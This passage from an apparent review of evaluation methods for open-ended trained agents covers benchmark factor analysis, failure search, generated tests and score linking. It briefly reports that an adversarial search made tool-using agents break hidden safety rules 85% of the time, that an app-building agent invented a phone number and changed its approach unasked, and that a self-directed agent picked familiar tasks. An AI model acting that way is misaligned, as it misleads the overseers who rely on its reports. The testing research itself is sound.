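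Like a complete evaluation set, factor analysis misses any competency that all agents have or all lack, because it describes only how agents differ. If every agent in a matrix got stuck in chasms, the chasm task's column would contain only low scores and be very easy to predict. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that prediction errors are smaller on benchmarks where models score alike than on those where scores vary widely. Testers could therefore drop the chasm task as redundant, and predictions from the matrix would still show an agent failing after it had learned to climb out.

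### Why the scores rise and fall together

Two tasks can correlate across agents without requiring the same skill. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in language-model scores is largely a stand-in for model size (the number of adjustable parameters). If so, it is misleading for researchers to label that factor "general ability".

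Suppose, for example, that a model's score on each of two skills is the sum of a shared size effect, with a standard deviation of 3 points across models, and an independent part, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Each score has a variance of 9 + 1 = 10, of which 9 is shared, so the correlation between the scores is 0.9. Among models of the same size, the correlation is zero. A factor analysis of the whole group would find one strong factor, even though the skills have nothing in common except that larger models are better at both.

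Kearns fitted a statistical model in which an AI model's size affects its capabilities and its capabilities affect its scores, with some measurement error. On data from a large public leaderboard, this fitted better than ordinary factor analysis, even after penalising complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than a method that combines factors with scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and training.

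A correlation between skills that comes from model size is still useful to a developer who wants to predict the next language model's scores, as long as new models differ in size. Someone testing successive versions of one agent can't rely on that correlation, because the agent's network never changes size. Longer training might also improve many skills together, but testers would have to show that.

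Similar training can also make models look alike. Krumdick and colleagues avoided the leaderboard that Kearns used because most of its thousands of models are adaptations of a few base models. Their own 65 models come from 26 organisations, yet one factor still dominates, so the pattern isn't only the result of including many closely related models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that removing all the other models from the same developer had no clear effect on their predictions, but removing models with very similar score profiles made the predictions measurably worse. Models therefore seem to resemble one another across companies, perhaps because the companies use similar methods and material. If so, some of the clustering comes from how people currently train language models, and it could weaken when somebody trains one differently.

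The choice of benchmarks could also exaggerate clustering. Haznitrama and colleagues chose ten widely recognised benchmarks with scores for over 100 models, which favours tests of whatever developers already care about. Maimon and colleagues' short suite for new models consists of the 12 tasks that the shared factors explain best, which are the most typical of the collection. Zeng and Papailiopoulos partly address this concern by merging near-duplicate benchmarks before the analysis. When they also removed every benchmark on the same topic as the one they were predicting, the error did not detectably change. The structure they found therefore extends across topics, but their check can't show how benchmarks that nobody has built would fit in.

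Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that a benchmark isn't unnecessary just because its scores are currently predictable, since running it can still show where a model fails. They also built an estimator that rates the reliability of each prediction, based on how much evidence the matrix contains and how much different methods disagree. The median error was 1.8 points for the fifth of predictions it rated most reliable. The estimator helps a developer decide which benchmarks to skip, but it can only rate predictions for benchmarks already in the matrix.

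### Agents unlike those in the matrix

Predictions are least reliable for the agents that testers most want to know about. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos's summary, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) showed that predictions are reliable only when the new model performs similarly to the models used to build the predictor. A model that is better than all its predecessors does not meet this condition.

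In the invented matrix, no earlier agent scored more than 80 on Maze. Suppose another task, Tower, requires such good navigation that agents score zero on it until they are good enough to score about 85 on Maze. All three agents have therefore scored zero on Tower. If a new agent scores 95 on Maze, testers can't tell from the earlier rows whether it will score 0 or 90 on Tower, because all the earlier agents were below the threshold. Testing more agents like A, B and C wouldn't help, and neither would adding more tests that those agents could already do.

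BenchPress predicted scores for 27 new models using only data from models released before each one, and its errors were still moderate once it had five scores from the new model. Within its matrix, high-scoring models were also easier to predict than low-scoring ones. But many of the 27 were presumably not the best models of their day, so the median error is weak evidence of how well the method predicts record-breaking models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found that predictions for the newest third of their models were worse when they trained on the oldest third than when they trained on the middle third. Developers can reduce this problem by continually adding recent models to the matrix, but each new model has to take many tests before it helps predict the next one.

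Open-ended training makes the condition harder to meet, because it is supposed to produce agents that can do things their predecessors couldn't. None of the language-model studies tested such agents, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos list robots and other embodied agents among the areas where their approach is untried. The best available hint comes from Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek agents, whose memory seemed to improve from stage to stage while their ability to count objects got worse. A tester who had dropped the counting test to save time, because both scores rose together in another group of agents, would have wrongly predicted that counting had improved.

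## Whether tests that grow with the generator restore coverage

If a suite goes out of date because the training tasks keep changing, testers can change the tests too. They can generate new instances of the same kinds of task, search for tasks the agent fails, have an AI model propose new kinds of task, or give the agent a few long, realistic tasks and examine closely what it did. Each approach improves coverage in a different sense.

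### New layouts for the same tasks

*Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) presents a benchmark of 37 small grid-based tasks. A program lays out each task from a seed, a number that fixes its random choices. In one task, the agent has to find two keys and open two doors in the right order, and every seed gives a different layout. Four difficulty levels control features such as the size of the grid.

Fresh seeds stop an agent from succeeding by memorizing layouts. They also keep the score a fair estimate of average performance over everything the program can produce, so they maintain coverage measured as a share of probability. They don't increase the share of competencies covered, because the new layouts still belong to the same 37 kinds of task.

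Agentick's leaderboard is a fixed suite. It uses the same 25 seeds for each task and difficulty level, for a total of 3,700 episodes, so that every agent plays identical episodes. The seeds are public, so a developer could train on them. Drawing new seeds for each agent would prevent this and add little noise to the overall score. If each episode counted as a pass or a fail, the choice of seeds would rarely shift an average over 3,700 episodes by more than 0.016, but it could shift the average for one task at one difficulty level, which has only 25 episodes, by 0.2.

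### Searching for failures

Random layouts are an inefficient way to test an agent that rarely fails. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained simulated humanoids to stay on their feet. The median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Testers would have needed over 300,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than the agent had used in training.

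Uesato and colleagues found failures faster by using the training log. Early versions of an agent fall much more often than the final one, so the log contains many falls. They trained a neural network on it to predict, from the starting pose, whether the agent would fall. To test the final agent, they sampled many poses, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell. The median humanoid agent took 33 episodes to fall. For a simulated racing car, the median number of episodes needed to find a failure dropped from 1,000 to 5.

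The method assumes that weaker versions of an agent fail in ways related to the final version's failures. Open-ended training could easily make this false. OpenAI's early hiders never faced a seeker that could ride a box, so a predictor trained on their defeats couldn't have identified the shelters that such a seeker would get into.

#### Counting the tests

Suppose an agent fails on 1 task in 100,000. By the rule of three, testers need about 300,000 random tasks for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Now suppose that a predictor flags 1 task in 1,000 as risky, and that the flagged tasks include 80% of those on which the agent fails. The failure rate among flagged tasks is

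0.8 × (1/100,000) ÷ (1/1,000) = 0.008

or 1 in 125. About 375 tests on flagged tasks then give the same 95% chance, which is 800 times fewer. The testers still have to generate about 375,000 tasks to get 375 flagged ones, but scoring a task with the predictor takes far less computation than running the agent on it.

The other 20% of failures are in unflagged tasks, which this search does not cover. If the developers fixed every failure in the flagged tasks, the agent would still fail on 1 task in 500,000, and further searches with the same predictor would find none of the remaining failures.

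Testers can avoid this problem by giving every task some chance of selection and weighting the results. If the search picks a task 800 times as often as random sampling would, a failure on it counts as 1/800 of a failure. Uesato and colleagues used such weights to estimate the humanoid's failure rate. With 95% confidence, they came within a factor of three of the true rate after 15,000 episodes, while random sampling needed 510,000. A weighted search can therefore find bad cases and also improve coverage as a share of probability, but it can't guarantee that the testers have seen the worst case.

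#### Recent searches

*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses more of the training log. It trains a world model on the log's step-by-step records to predict how an episode of each candidate task would unfold. A search then picks 50 candidates to run in the real simulator. On a parking task, the best version found an average of 14.5 new failures in 50 tests, while random sampling found 0.5. The best search with an older type of predictor found 11.2, so most of the gain over random sampling on this task came from the search rather than the world model.

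They also found that stored failures become outdated. When they reran 4,547 parking setups with the final agent, 71 recorded failures had become passes and 20 recorded passes had become failures. An agent can therefore pass a suite made of past failures and still fail in other cases. In Uesato and colleagues' work, one humanoid passed every starting pose on which it had failed in training but still fell from others.

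The predictor may also be weaker on unfamiliar tasks. For setups like those in the log, DreamTest ranked a random failure above a random pass about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 63% for parking slots absent from training, but was 81% for starting positions outside the training range.

A search can find many failures of the same kind. To get more variety, Samvelyan divided a simulated football pitch into 160 zones by ball position. The search kept separate records for each zone and looked for situations where a trained agent did much worse than a reference player would have. This spreads the tests over the pitch, but someone had to choose ball position as the feature to vary.

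### Changing the environment while the rules stay fixed

*OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies search to AI agents that use software tools. Each scenario has a harmless objective and a hidden set of safety rules that defines which outcomes are unsafe. The objective and rules stay fixed while a search program alters the environment around the agent, using the results of each round to choose the next changes.

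The collection has over 10,000 scenarios in 50 domains, and a typical one takes 97 tool calls. Chen and colleagues tested 15 agents with five underlying models each, for a total of 75 configurations. The search made agents break the safety rules 85% of the time. Its advantage over a search that changed only the instructions was about 2% in the simplest scenarios and 17% in the most complex ones. This suggests that tests with an unchanging environment miss more as tasks get longer and more complex. The 85% is not an estimate of how often these agents break rules in ordinary use, because the search was designed to make them do so and had several rounds to succeed.

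Fixed rules let testers compare agents even though the environments differ. But the scenarios can reveal only the kinds of harm their rules describe.

### Letting a model propose the tests

None of these searches adds a new kind of task. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, give that job to a language model, which they call the scientist. It repeats four steps:

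1. It looks at a random selection of earlier tasks and writes a new family of tasks as a computer program, including instructions and a way to score the answers.
2. It checks the program for errors and adjusts the difficulty.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The model under test, called the subject, attempts the tasks, and the system records consistent successes and failures.

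Five thousand rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4o as both scientist and subject produced 1,330 new tasks, at about 10 cents each. A clustering program sorted them into 25 groups, such as puzzles, legal questions and code. About 20% of proposals still passed the novelty check at the end. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the scientist and GPT-4o was still the subject, 5,000 rounds produced 2,873 tasks in 46 groups.

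This approach comes closest to improving the share of competencies covered, since it can add tasks that no human tester thought of. But the novelty check compares descriptions of tasks, so two proposed tasks can pass it and still test the same skill. The count also depends heavily on the scientist, the model that writes the tasks. It roughly doubled for GPT-4o when another model wrote them, though GPT-4o's abilities hadn't changed, so neither total is a count of what it could do. Repeated runs with the same scientist gave similar collections of tasks, so running it again is unlikely to fill the gaps.

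All the tasks were single questions with text answers. The method would need to be extended considerably before it could test an agent in a world like XLand.

### Reading a few long tasks closely

Kapoor and colleagues call their alternative "open-world evaluation". An agent works on one or a handful of tasks that would take a person days or weeks, usually in a real setting such as Apple's App Store. People then read the record of what the agent did instead of relying on one score.

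These evaluations mainly extend the range of difficulty. One developer used Claude agents to build a compiler that could handle the Linux kernel, at a cost of about $20,000, and few benchmarks could include a task of that size. But a handful of tasks can't cover much of a task space, whether coverage is measured by number of tasks, probability or competencies. Close reading does show more of what happens within each task. The researchers learned this way that their app-building agent had invented a phone number and had changed its approach, without being asked, to use less computation.

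The main limit on doing more of this may be the time experts need to read the records, rather than money. The app experiment cost $1,000, of which only $25 went on developing the app and the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review. The record of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (word fragments), and Kapoor and colleagues warn that even automated analysis may miss important behaviour.

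### Scores from different dates

If an agent scores 80% on generated tests in January and its successor scores 70% on new tests in June, the successor may be worse or the tests may be harder. Open-world evaluations have this problem even if the task stays the same, because the agent may find more help online a year later.

The simplest remedy is to run January's agent on June's tests, if the developers have kept a copy of the agent. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, build a more complex version of this for language models. They start with a fixed set of questions, whose difficulty they calculate from the answers of nine reference models. If a new model is too strong or too weak for these questions, they use a search to generate about 50 more that the model passes roughly half the time. The nine reference models also answer the new questions, so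 that their difficulty can be measured on the same scale as the original set.

On refusing harmful requests, the strongest reference model had an ability of 1.05 on this scale. A new model, Falcon-H1R-7B, scored 3.60 on the full fixed set and 4.91 on a shorter test with questions selected from it. After the search added questions, the two estimates were 3.28 and 3.12. For another model, phi-4, the two estimates remained about half a unit apart.

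This link to the old scale weakens as models improve. By the method's formula, the strongest reference model would pass a question five units above its ability only 0.7% of the time. Each reference model attempts each question 40 times, and all the attempts would usually fail, so testers could tell that the question was hard but not how hard. They would have to add stronger reference models to measure its difficulty.

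A common scale also assumes that the old and new tests measure the same thing. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) converts scores from different benchmarks to one scale by fitting a rising curve to each. This implies that every benchmark ranks the models in the same order, so the method includes an optional correction for tasks that don't fit.

The assumption looks doubtful for agent safety. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four benchmarks and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.10, below the 0.25 that four unrelated rankings would average. Swapping one of these benchmarks for another would therefore change the ranking even if the models stayed the same.

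### Every new task needs a scoring rule

Somebody has to check that each new task makes sense and is scored correctly. *Graph2Eval* (2025) reports that automatically generated tasks for agents often have inconsistent instructions or no solution. In a survey by Lu and colleagues, people judged 92% of GPT-4o's tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scores, but less so on tasks they rated very difficult. Testers need these difficult tasks most as agents improve.

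Even the examples that Lu and colleagues highlight are questionable. In one, GPT-4o had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalize each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" in place, and Lu and colleagues present this as a failure to follow simple instructions. But the second step had already turned "dog" into "Dog", so a program that matched letters exactly would have given the same answer. In another example, which they call surprisingly good spatial reasoning, GPT-4o gives a pyramid two conflicting heights, 3 units from base to apex and 5 units in total.

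OpenART's scoring is more reliable because each scenario has to pass automatic checks on known safe and unsafe outcomes. Human auditors found 99.3% of a sample of the scoring programs correct. If the sample was representative, about 70 of 10,000 scenarios still have faulty scoring. These errors hardly matter when agents break the rules 85% of the time. But an agent that breaks them in 1 scenario in 1,000 would commit only ten violations in 10,000 scenarios, and scoring errors could outnumber them.

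### Generators that share a blind spot

A test generator may leave out the same things as the training generator. Hand-written tasks revealed that XLand's final agent got stuck in chasms, but no number of tests from XLand's own generator would have shown this. A shared gap is worse than a random one because the agent is most likely to fail on what it never practised.

With language models, the two generators can easily end up alike. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) develops models alongside the tasks that challenge them, and its instructions for writing tasks extend those that Lu and colleagues used for testing. If developers trained a model this way and then tested it with Lu and colleagues' method, any habit that the shared instructions encourage would affect both the training tasks and the test tasks.

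*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes a language-model agent with such habits. The agent could choose its own tasks, and it tended to choose kinds common in its training data. It solved these very well but failed on deliberately vague tasks from users. Testers who relied on the tasks it chose would have greatly overestimated its ability.

Lu and colleagues recommend using several models to propose tests, which should help. Claude's tasks covered most of what GPT-4o's did and added more. But models trained on similar text may still overlook the same things, so it makes sense to keep some tests that people write without looking at the generator.

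### A search needs something to look for

Uesato and colleagues could search for falls because they had defined a fall as the head dropping below a certain height. But even a clear definition of failure may not be enough to guide a search. In Cart Pole, a simple balancing task, every successful run earns the same reward. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) points out that a search guided by reward therefore can't distinguish a comfortable pass from a near miss. One alternative is to choose tests far from those the agent has already passed, on the assumption that failures lie close together.

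Searching for abilities that nobody has thought to score is even harder. When the XLand agent made a ramp by throwing a slab, the reward recorded only that it had reached the pyramid. A search for failures would have missed that episode because the agent succeeded. Model-proposed tests can reveal unexpected successes, but only on tasks that the scientist proposes and knows how to score. People reading records can notice things that no rule mentions, as they did with the phone number, but they can read only a few records.

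### Keeping a fixed core

Testers can run the same core of tests on every agent and use the rest of their budget for new layouts, searches and proposed tasks. The core doesn't need to be large. If 2,000 of 10,000 random pass-or-fail tests stay fixed, chance in which tests were drawn would rarely move the average score on the core by more than about 0.02. That is precise enough for most comparisons, and the other 8,000 tests can change.

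Testers should use the fixed and changing parts of the suite to improve each other. If a search finds an important failure, they can add that task to the fixed core and check every later agent on it. If a model proposes a useful new kind of task, they can test saved versions of the agent on it to find out when the ability appeared. Lu and colleagues did something similar when they gave all 1,330 of GPT-4o's tasks to a weaker model, Llama 3 8B, with the same instructions and scoring.

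Old tests may be worth keeping even after every agent passes them. They no longer help testers find the best agent, but testers can use them to check whether a new agent has lost an ability, as happened with counting in OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents.
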